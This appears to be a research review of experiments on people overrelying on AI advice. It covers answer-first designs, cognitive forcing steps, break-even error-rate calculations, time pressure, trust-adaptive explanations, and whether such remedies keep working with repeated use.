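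When a task has no single answer to commit to, as is true of many tasks, people can instead work alone for a while before using the AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee's *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* tested this with 393 people from Prolific. Participants acted as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. They had seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and had to write an essay explaining their decision.

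The researchers randomly assigned people to have access to a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the task, the last third, all of it or none of it. The chatbot had all seven documents loaded. People in pilot tests took about 20 minutes without a limit, so the researchers set limits of 10 minutes (too short) and 30 minutes (ample).

Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for made-up content, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the seven documents as they could remember.

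| Chatbot access | Essay, 10 minutes | Essay, 30 minutes | Recall, 10 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

Comparing early with late access isolates the effect of timing, because both groups had the chatbot for a third of the time and worked alone for the rest. With 10 minutes, early access led to essay scores twice as high as late access did, but with 30 minutes, the late-access group had the higher average. The effect of the chatbot's timing therefore depended on how long people had (*p* < 0.001 for the interaction between access and time).

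The separate comparisons are less clear. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. When we pool the 30-minute groups, the two that started alone scored about 1.2 points higher than the two that started with the chatbot, with a standard error of about 0.4. That suggests a real advantage for starting alone, but we chose this grouping after seeing the results.

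Late access also did not raise the average essay score above that of people who never had the chatbot, but it did make essays more balanced. When people had 30 minutes, essays in both groups contained about five valid arguments, and the difference between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42 with late access, compared with 4.41 without the chatbot (*p* < 0.05). People who had formed a view alone apparently used the chatbot to find points on the other side.

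People who started with the chatbot gained little from the extra 20 minutes. Compared with the 10-minute groups, they made at most 0.3 more arguments that the chatbot had not also given them, while those who started alone made about two more. Even people with early access, who spent the last 20 minutes without the chatbot, added few ideas of their own. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered fewer documents than those who never had it, and judged the trustworthiness of the sources correctly less often (34% against 44%).

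Late access helped little when people had only 10 minutes. They had less than seven minutes to read seven documents and start an essay before the chatbot appeared. Once it did, they added only 0.68 arguments on average. In their accounts of the task, 38% indicated that they couldn't use the chatbot effectively.

The experiment measured essay quality and memory, not whether people accepted wrong advice. In their tests, Zhi and colleagues found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so participants probably had few errors to catch. The results show that early help can narrow people's thinking even when it is accurate. Still, someone who has read and remembers the documents is presumably better prepared to notice an error.

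### When answering first helps

People need enough time to form a real first answer. With a tight deadline, they may enter a guess just to unlock the AI's answer, or have no time left to use it. How much time they need depends on the task, so an organisation should time people working without the AI before it requires them to answer first. If most of them can't finish by the deadline, showing the AI's answer earlier is probably better.

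They also need some ability to do the task alone. Participants in the meal experiment could often find the right ingredient without help, so delaying the AI's wrong suggestion protected answers that were often correct. In Joaquin's investment task, people's first answers were biased and the advice was accurate, so protecting those answers did harm. Whether a delay helps depends on whether people or the AI are more often right when they disagree, since an AI that is better on average may still be worse on a recognisable group of cases.

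Finally, people must be willing to revise their first answer. Suppose a reviewer working alone would get 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and the AI would get 85 right. Both are right on 60 cases and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 35, where the AI is right on 25 and the reviewer on 10.

| When the AI disagrees, the reviewer | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 70 |
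| Switches 5% of the time, whoever is right | 71 |
| Switches half the time, whoever is right | 78 |
| Always switches | 85 |
| Switches 80% of the time if the AI is right and 30% if it is wrong | 87 |

A reviewer who switches as rarely as the veterinary radiologists gets almost no benefit from the AI. Always switching to the AI's answer adds 15 correct decisions, but it makes answering first pointless. Answering first is worthwhile when people reconsider the cases where they disagree with the AI and can often tell which answer is right.

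Organisations can check whether the delay is working by saving the reviewer's first answer, the AI's answer and the reviewer's final answer for cases where the truth is known. If reviewers almost never switch to the AI's answer, they may need to see its evidence, or to record a reason for keeping their own answer when the AI disagrees. If they nearly always switch, even when their first answer was right, the delay isn't preventing overreliance.

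## What the remedies cost and when they are worth it

A remedy that stops people accepting wrong advice also uses up time or money, or leads them to reject some right advice. An organisation can measure five costs before adopting one:

- Extra time per decision. A 30-second wait has an obvious price, and the dynamic bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested also slowed people down. Some steps may take very little time. Gosline, who has tested added friction with firms such as Accenture, says in UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* that prompts and small delays improved accuracy without meaningfully lengthening the task.
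- Right advice that people now reject. In the 2021 meal experiment, this cost about five points of accuracy on the meals where the AI was right.
- Bonus money, including payments for answers that would have been right anyway or that people gamed.
- User dislike, although people in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs significantly worse only on complexity.
- Benefits that go mainly to people who already enjoy thinking. The meal experiment hinted at this but did not establish it.

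### The break-even error rate

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. On those cases, a remedy raises people's accuracy by *g* percentage points. On the remaining share, 1 − *e*, the AI is right and the remedy lowers people's accuracy by *l* points. Across all cases, the remedy therefore adds *e* × *g* points and takes away (1 − *e*) × *l*. It raises overall accuracy only if

*e* × *g* > (1 − *e*) × *l*

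which is the same as

*e* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

A remedy that raises accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 4 when the AI is right improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than 4 ÷ 24, or about 17%, of cases. These effects are slightly better than the estimates from the meal experiment. The table shows the remedy's effect on 10,000 decisions.

| AI error rate | Mistakes prevented | Mistakes added | Change in correct decisions |
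|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 500 | 300 | +200 |
| 5% | 100 | 380 | −280 |
| 1% | 20 | 396 | −376 |

The remedy works equally well on each wrong recommendation in all three rows, but at lower error rates there are fewer wrong recommendations to catch and more right ones where it can do harm. At an error rate of 1%, a remedy that reduces accuracy on right advice by just 1.1 percentage points lowers overall accuracy even if it catches every error.

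Estimates of *g* can be unreliable too. In Ghosh and colleagues' *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who had to name an assumption behind the AI's plan overrelied significantly less than people who answered what-if questions. But neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed", so the gain over doing nothing could be zero. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group even had lower odds of judging the work correctly than the "Proceed" group. That analysis also reversed the order of task difficulty, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

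### Adding time and the cost of mistakes

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but an employer may care much more about some mistakes than others. Let *M* be the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation, *F* the cost of rejecting a right one, *T* the cost of the extra time per decision and *B* any extra bonus per decision. With *g* and *l* written as fractions, the remedy is worth its price if

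*e* × *g* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *l* × *F* + *T* + *B*

Suppose the remedy in the table adds 14 seconds to each decision, the reviewer's time costs $36 an hour and there is no bonus. The extra time then costs 14 cents per decision. If rejecting correct advice costs $10, the remedy is worth using when accepting wrong advice costs more than $8.80 if the AI is wrong 25% of the time, $52 if it is wrong 5% of the time and $268 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

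Rare but severe errors can therefore justify a remedy that lowers accuracy. For a pharmacist checking doses, rejecting a correct AI recommendation might mean a $10 phone call to the doctor, while accepting a wrong one might lead to a $5,000 hospital stay. Even if only 1% of recommendations are wrong, the remedy prevents $10 of expected harm per decision and costs about 54 cents. The same remedy would waste money for someone checking product tags in an online shop, where neither mistake costs much.

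Severe errors justify a remedy only if the remedy catches them. A forced pause that helps people notice swapped digits but not dangerous drug combinations has a high average effect size (*g*) but is almost useless against the errors that were meant to justify it.

Srinivasan and Thomason also suggest weighting the two kinds of mistake differently, since a company that makes an assistant for doctors may worry more about overreliance, for which it could be liable. The main score in their experiments counts both equally.

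### When the AI is more accurate than in the experiment

In many of these experiments, researchers planted errors in the AI's advice, so an employer's AI may make far fewer mistakes than the one used to test the remedy.

The AI's error rate also matters when choosing what to show people. Jain and colleagues found that showing raters their fact-checker's verdict helped most when the verdict was right and harmed most when it was wrong, while showing only the evidence helped without doing harm. But the AI was wrong on about 40% of the sentences the raters judged. If an AI were wrong 5% of the time, the extra help from its right verdicts might outweigh the harm from its wrong ones.

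*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested a more accurate AI. In three preregistered experiments, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as in a passport check. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, so it was wrong on three pairs in a block of 40. At that error rate, a remedy improves overall accuracy only if it gains more than 12 percentage points when the advice is wrong for every point it loses when the advice is right.

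In one experiment, people first answered alone and saw the AI's prediction only if it differed from their answer. They followed the AI less than people who saw its prediction immediately, and were more confident when rejecting wrong advice. But they also rejected correct advice more often.

The other two experiments hid the AI's output until people asked for it. People who asked for a "match" or "mismatch" label followed the AI more than when its output appeared automatically, while people who asked for a percentage showing how similar the faces were followed it less. None of the three designs significantly changed overall accuracy. Given the break-even condition, we would expect this from a remedy that helps in only 7.5% of cases, though it doesn't prove that the gains and losses cancelled exactly.

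A more accurate AI may also change *g* and *l*. If developers remove the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to spot, and *g* will fall. An organisation that upgrades its AI should therefore measure both again rather than only updating the error rate.

### Accuracy and speed under time pressure

Most experiments report accuracy and mention time only in passing. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. For each alien, they saw a list of symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines, and they had to find the medicine that treated the most symptoms. The best medicine earned 1 point, an acceptable medicine earned 0.5 and a wrong one earned 0.

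The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and named a symptom to support its choice. Some people never saw its advice, some saw it immediately (*AI first*), and some saw it after giving their own answer (*answer first*). A *mixed* group got one of these three arrangements at random for each alien.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw a clock counting down the session and a second clock showing a suggested 60 seconds per alien. Overreliance here means giving the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

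| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clocks: no AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| No clocks: AI first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No clocks: answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| No clocks: mixed | 0.73 | 76 | 50% |
| Clocks: no AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Clocks: AI first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Clocks: answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Clocks: mixed | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

The three kinds of assistance did not differ significantly in score, time or overreliance without the clocks. With the clocks, people who saw the AI's answer first were faster than those who answered first but overrelied more, and the two groups had about the same average score.

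The clocks raised overreliance in the AI-first group from 41% to 59% (*p* = 0.008). This is stronger evidence that time pressure increases overreliance than Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment provided. However, Swaroop and colleagues did not find a significant increase in a smaller experiment in which the same people worked with and without the clocks.

Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice took 14 seconds longer per alien than those in the AI-first group. At these average speeds, they would treat about 22 aliens in 20 minutes and score 17 points, while the AI-first group would treat about 29 aliens and score 22 points. The lower overreliance may be worth the slower work if a wrong medicine is dangerous, but may not be if patients are waiting.

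The best arrangement also seemed to depend on the person. The researchers split participants into two halves by how much they overrelied on the AI, then looked at the mixed group under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the half that overrelied more scored 55% when the AI's answer came first and 70% when they answered first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same either way and were faster with the AI first. The other half were generally faster and no less accurate with the AI first, even on hard puzzles.

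This suggests making only overreliers answer before seeing the AI's advice, and only on hard cases. But Swaroop and colleagues found the pattern by exploring their data and did not test the rule on new participants. The mixed group under time pressure also had only about 46 people, judging by the reported statistics.

### Adding friction only to some cases

A remedy that lowers accuracy when applied to every decision can raise it when applied only to doubtful cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, applying the remedy to every decision resulted in 280 fewer correct decisions. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of those cases as doubtful, and these contain 300 of the AI's 500 errors. Applying the remedy only to them prevents 60 mistakes and adds 28, a net gain of 32 correct decisions. The extra work falls from 39 hours to 4.

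Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a way to find which cases people should review. They estimated how often people classify a statement correctly at each level of AI confidence, then compared this with how often the AI would be right alone. If the AI reports 95% confidence and that figure is reliable, its answers will be right 95% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 90% of the time, having them review those cases lowers accuracy.

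In a fact-checking experiment, people did worse than the AI on cases where it was confident, because they put too much weight on their own judgment. The most accurate policy was to accept the AI's answer automatically when it was confident and send the rest to people. Showing people the AI's assessment of those uncertain cases barely improved their accuracy. The researchers used the first stage to predict the accuracy of five policies, and in the second stage each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

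Their policy maximises accuracy, so it leaves confident errors uncaught no matter how much harm they do. In some jobs, a better policy would choose cases by the error rate multiplied by the cost of an error. A recommendation with a 10% chance of being wrong and $1,000 at stake deserves more scrutiny than one with a 40% chance and $10 at stake.

People may also still miss an AI's errors when uncertain cases are sent to them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 items about which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (*p* = 0.006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (not significant, *p* = 0.213). The researchers interpret this gap as overreliance, though not in the strict sense, since people did no worse on the AI's errors than they did without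 help. Still, they gained little on the cases where an organisation most needs human judgment. Similarly, in the student-prediction experiment, giving people more time when the AI was unsure did little without a label showing that it was unsure.

### Adding friction only for some people

A reviewer's past behaviour predicts overreliance better than a personality test does. Swaroop and colleagues could use participants' behaviour in the first half of the session to predict who would overrely in the second half, but none of the personality measures they tried, including need for cognition, was a significant predictor. An employer could add a forced step only for reviewers who accept many of the known errors in test cases.

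Srinivasan and Thomason adjusted the assistance as people's trust changed. Doctors in their study accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Besides the ten-second pauses, the researchers tried *counter-explanations*, which give a reason or two why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing these only when trust was high reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Showing them every time helped less, and with an overconfident AI it left highly trusting people worse off than showing none, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely.

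A later test of the idea used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. The model added a supporting explanation when trust was low and a counter-explanation when trust was high.

| | Ordinary advice | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected, low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accuracy, high or low trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

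These figures cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. If they hold elsewhere, adapting to trust avoids the usual trade-off, because people accept wrong advice less often and right advice more often.

Timing a remedy to moments of high or low trust would be hard at work, where few reviewers get immediate feedback or rate their trust after every case. Researchers tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier answers, and all of them were poor at identifying those moments.

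Other systems learn which kind of help to give. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) describes research that used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, to fit the support to the person and the situation, and decisions became more accurate.

Selective help can also make people overrely more on the advice they do get. In the untimed alien experiment, people in the mixed group overrelied more on AI-first advice than people who got it every time (*p* = 0.001). Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. It disappeared under time pressure.

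In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that withheld its advice on some personal finance decisions. They chose those decisions at random and kept the quality of the advice the same, so any difference came from how people reacted to the withholding. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice they received, apparently because they had fewer recommendations to weigh against their own judgment. People who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less.

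All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement. If the AI were less reliable, the same reaction could lead self-described experts to accept more of its errors. A trial of a remedy that adds friction to only some cases therefore needs to measure reliance both with and without friction.

### Misjudging how much time AI saves

People may misjudge how much time a forced step adds because they misjudge how fast AI-assisted work is without it. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 1,237 people using 24 short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Of these, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take, and the other 836 did the tasks, either alone or with a GPT-4o chatbot.

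People expected the chatbot to save 68.5 seconds per task. It saved no significant amount of time overall, but it saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. Predictions for working alone were accurate to within about three seconds on average, but tasks with the chatbot took 58 seconds longer than predicted. The chatbot needed only about three seconds to reply. Most of the remaining time went to writing prompts and to reading and using the replies.

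In this experiment, a 15-second check would have made working with AI about 15 seconds slower than working alone. A manager who believes that AI saves 68 seconds might expect the check to still leave a saving of 53 seconds.

Users may make the opposite mistake and object to a check that takes little time. The chatbot did make the tasks feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale of effort, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. An added step requires some effort, so it may feel slower than it is. It may most disappoint people who dislike thinking, since they expected the largest time savings. However, the study did not test added steps, and its tasks took less than five minutes, whereas AI can save far more time on long tasks. Tools that show advice automatically also don't require users to write a prompt.

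An organisation can time similar cases done without AI, with AI, and with AI plus the remedy. The difference between the last two is the extra time to use in the break-even calculation. Comparing the first and last shows whether using AI with the remedy still saves time.

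## Whether the effects last with repeated use

The break-even calculation uses a remedy's measured effect, and most experiments measured it when the remedy was new to participants. Shaw and Nave's participants answered seven puzzles, those in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues judged 24 scored meals, and the alien experiment lasted 20 minutes. A reviewer at work, however, might answer the same forced question 40 times a day for a year.

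Such short sessions show how people respond to an unfamiliar step, but not whether they still read the question in the third week. They also tend to include many AI errors, whereas a reviewer whose AI is wrong once in 100 cases might go days without seeing one.

### How an effect could change

The effect of a remedy could weaken or grow, and different causes would leave different traces in the data.

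| What changes | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| People click through the step | They spend less time on it, their written answers get shorter, and they accept more wrong advice again |
| People learn where the AI fails | They reject more errors of familiar kinds and still accept right advice, but miss new kinds of error |
| People's own skill grows or fades | Their accuracy on cases without AI rises or falls |
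| People stop looking because errors are rare | They miss more planted errors the longer they have gone without seeing one |

In the inequality *q* × *d* × *V* > *C*, rare errors lower *q*, the person's estimate of how often the AI is wrong. But practice can raise *d*, the chance of catching an error, and lower *C*, the effort of checking, so a remedy could work better after a month than on the first day.

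If an organisation's override rate falls by half, reviewers may have stopped checking, or the AI may have improved. The organisation can't distinguish these causes from the override rate alone, so it also needs some cases with known AI errors and some that people judge without AI.

### Fact-checkers with more practice

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared less and more practised people, which few studies have done. Their study tested different kinds of AI assistance, so it doesn't show whether bonuses or forced steps keep working. In an early wave, separate groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. These results cover the same 280 low-confidence sentences as the bonus analysis.

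| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.4% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | roughly 40% | 69.8% |

Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The quotations seem to have mattered most, since raters who saw only the search results did about as well as unaided raters (68.7%). Another group, who saw two AI arguments, one for each possible verdict, did not overrely but were no more accurate than unaided raters.

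Jain and colleagues ran a later wave when the pool of raters had more experience. Unaided raters now got 74.1% of the same 280 sentences right. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together got 70.0% right, significantly fewer than unaided raters (*p* = 0.004). Without the confidence figure, the difference was not significant.

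Part of the harm may follow from the raters' own improvement, because copying the AI lowers accuracy more for better raters. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences. If raters copied its verdict on a random three in ten sentences and judged the rest as they would alone, those who are 67.3% accurate alone would lose about 2 percentage points. Those who are 74.1% accurate would lose about 4, which is the size of the drop in the later wave.

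The evidence that search results and quotations stopped helping is weaker. Their estimated benefit, in log-odds, was 0.31 in the early wave and apparently about 0.11 in the later one. The standard error of this 0.2 drop is roughly 0.17, so the benefit may not have shrunk at all. The change for the full output is better supported, because its estimated effect on accuracy fell from slightly positive to −0.32, a shift of about two standard errors.

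Besides practice, the two waves also differed in who took part. Each group had its own raters in the early wave, but the later wave was open to the whole pool, and people could join several groups. Some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Jain and colleagues compared averages and did not follow individuals, so they cannot rule out that better raters were more likely to return. An organisation that chose its AI display by testing new staff should still retest it with experienced staff.

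### Studies over days and weeks

There is little direct evidence on repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use the algorithm. Those trials tested the effects of giving people an algorithm, which is a broader question than whether a remedy for overreliance lasts.

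*When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which participants from South Korean universities rated the credit of ten companies per session. They gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's, and could earn 50,000 to 100,000 won (about $45 to $90) for good performance. Their first estimates remained strong anchors, though people who also saw the company's previous credit score depended on them less. Because everyone answered first and could earn the reward, the experiments can't show how long either answering first or the reward makes a difference.

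A month of AI use may also affect how well people judge without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people who judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. After each first judgment, a chatbot argued for the right answer, which improved accuracy by 21% on average. Participants then judged new items alone, and did 15.3% worse in week 4 than at the start.

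That looks like fading skill, but the accuracy of people's first judgments, before they talked to the chatbot, did not change significantly over the month. The test after the chat had only four new items per session, so a single answer moved a person's score by 25 points. The study also had no comparison group that went the month without the chatbot.

Participants also came to agree with the AI more often. In this study that was reasonable, because Rani and colleagues had removed the items their system got wrong in testing. The same increase in agreement would be dangerous with an AI that makes mistakes, but the study can't show whether people would have noticed the mistakes.

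Field studies have examined trust and learning more than remedies for overreliance. De Jong describes a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time, although they recognised its imperfections. In another, by Riedl and Bogert, chess players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. Suffel's planned experiment on answer order and warnings would follow people over repeated decisions, which is closer to what employers need to know.

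### What happens when the remedy stops

An organisation could use a remedy as training and then remove it if people kept checking the AI's advice without it. Otherwise, the remedy would have to stay on the screen. A few experiments have tested people after removing the AI or the remedy, though mostly within one session.

The most encouraging result comes from *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), in which 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their learning. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. In a later test without AI, it raised the odds of a right answer by about half, enough to turn a 50% chance into 60%.

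Maier and colleagues also tested a reward scheme in which a correct answer earned 10 points if the person had used no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the whole solution. They found no evidence that this changed either outcome. The experiment measured skill at fractions, which may not predict whether people check an AI's answers for mistakes.

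Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested checking more directly in *Who Thinks First?*, an experiment with 398 people. One group wrote an essay with a chatbot that would not draft text until they had written their own position and a supporting argument, while another had a full chatbot from the start. Everyone then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without AI help, and the first group finished faster than the second.

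However, they were not clearly better at finding the errors. The comparison also made a benefit easier to find, because the passages drew on the same four source summaries as the essay. People who had worked harder on the essay may have known those sources better without becoming more careful checkers in general.

*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the behavioural research company BIT, tested whether effects carry over to new problems. People were given scenarios that tend to produce biased decisions. One group had no AI, one could ask it for advice, one had to consult it, and one had to consult a version that prompted them to reflect instead of giving answers. All the groups then faced two new scenarios without AI, and the size of their biases did not differ significantly.

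This is weak evidence that the benefit of reflection doesn't carry over, because there was little benefit to begin with. One of the repeated biases had not appeared in the group without AI the first time. The other was the reluctance to abandon something already paid for, and only the version that gave direct advice had reduced it significantly. Also, 94% of the people without AI finished, but only 65% of those with the reflective version did. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, so the results may not apply to an employer whose reviewers are less patient.

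Removing a step that forces people to think might even increase their reliance on AI. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, 34 people each answered eight customer questions, four with a forcing step and four without, in random order. When there was no step, people who had to write their own answer first on the other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for people whose step highlighted relevant passages. The researchers suggest that people were making up for their earlier effort. With about 11 people per group and a *p*-value of 0.09, the study doesn't establish that a rebound occurs, but it is a reason to look for one in a larger trial.

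### A comparison with security warnings

Computer security researchers have studied this problem for longer. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports that people who see the same security warnings repeatedly pay less and less attention to them and follow them less often, which psychologists call *habituation*. *When not to help* (2025) describes a similar problem, *alert fatigue*, in which frequent unimportant alerts make people less responsive to critical ones.

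These findings apply only by analogy to remedies for overreliance. People can often dismiss a warning with one click, but a reviewer who must type in an invoice total has to look at the invoice every time, and software can check the figure. A required comment is easier to evade, since a reviewer can write "looks fine" in every case. Steps with an answer that software can verify should therefore stay most effective with repeated use, but none of the studies above tested this.

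The analogy gives another reason to add a forced step only to doubtful cases. *Safety Nudges* recommends concentrating on serious concerns and limiting redundant warnings. Its experiment can't show whether this preserves attention, because every participant had a period without visible warnings followed by a period with them.

### A trial that would answer the question

Wang and Baiocchi describe a trial design for AI assistance that separates the effect of its novelty from the effect of getting used to it. The trial needs four groups: people who have the assistance throughout, people who never have it, people who start late and people who stop early. The same design would also work for testing a remedy for overreliance, such as accuracy incentives or extra deliberation time.

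Suppose reviewers check invoices with AI advice in eight 40-minute sessions over four weeks. The remedy for overreliance is to type in the total from the original document before seeing the AI's figure. Reviewers are randomly assigned to four groups, which are compared on the last two sessions. The figures in this table are invented.

| Sessions 1–6 | Sessions 7–8 | Wrong advice accepted in sessions 7–8 |
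|---|---|---|
| No step | No step | 60% |
| No step | Step | 44% |
| Step | Step | 52% |
| Step | No step | 57% |

With these results, the step lowers acceptance of wrong advice by 16 points when the step is new, even among experienced reviewers. Acceptance is 8 points higher among people who have had the step for weeks than among people who have just started, so half of the effect has worn off. People who lost the step have an acceptance rate 3 points lower than people who never had it, which would be a small lasting benefit.

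Each session could have 40 cases with AI advice and 10 without, the latter to track people's own skill. To test vigilance, half of each group would see four wrong recommendations per session from the start. The other half would see one per session until session 7, and then four. Some errors in the final session should be of a new kind, to show whether people have learned to check advice or only to recognise familiar mistakes. The researchers would also record how often people reject correct advice, how long they spend on the step and how many drop out.

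Switching the step on and off at random for each case would take fewer resources, but Wang and Baiocchi show that this kind of design gives biased results when earlier experience changes later behaviour. The alien experiment showed a possible sign of this problem, since people who got AI-first advice only some of the time relied on it more.

About 250 people per group would need to finish the trial to give a 90% chance of detecting an 8-point difference, assuming people accept about half of the wrong advice and each person's decisions have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. Losses on right advice would still be uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so an employer with a very accurate AI would need a larger trial.

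Keeping that many people is feasible. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) aimed for about 1,140 people, and 992 completed five daily chatbot sessions. They paid $20 an hour plus $4 for completing the study. They also found that several changes came from repeated exposure to the chatbot rather than the feature they were testing, so the trial needs a group that never gets the step.

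More people would probably drop out over four weeks than over five days. If a fifth drop out, the trial would need about 1,250 recruits, and paying them $20 an hour would cost at most about $133,000. Testing an accuracy bonus in the same way would take three more groups, because both remedies can share the group that gets neither, and would bring the total to about 2,200 people.

An employer can run a simpler version by introducing the step to each team in a randomly chosen week and planting known errors throughout. If teams that have just started catch more of these errors than teams that started two months earlier, the step's effect is probably wearing off.
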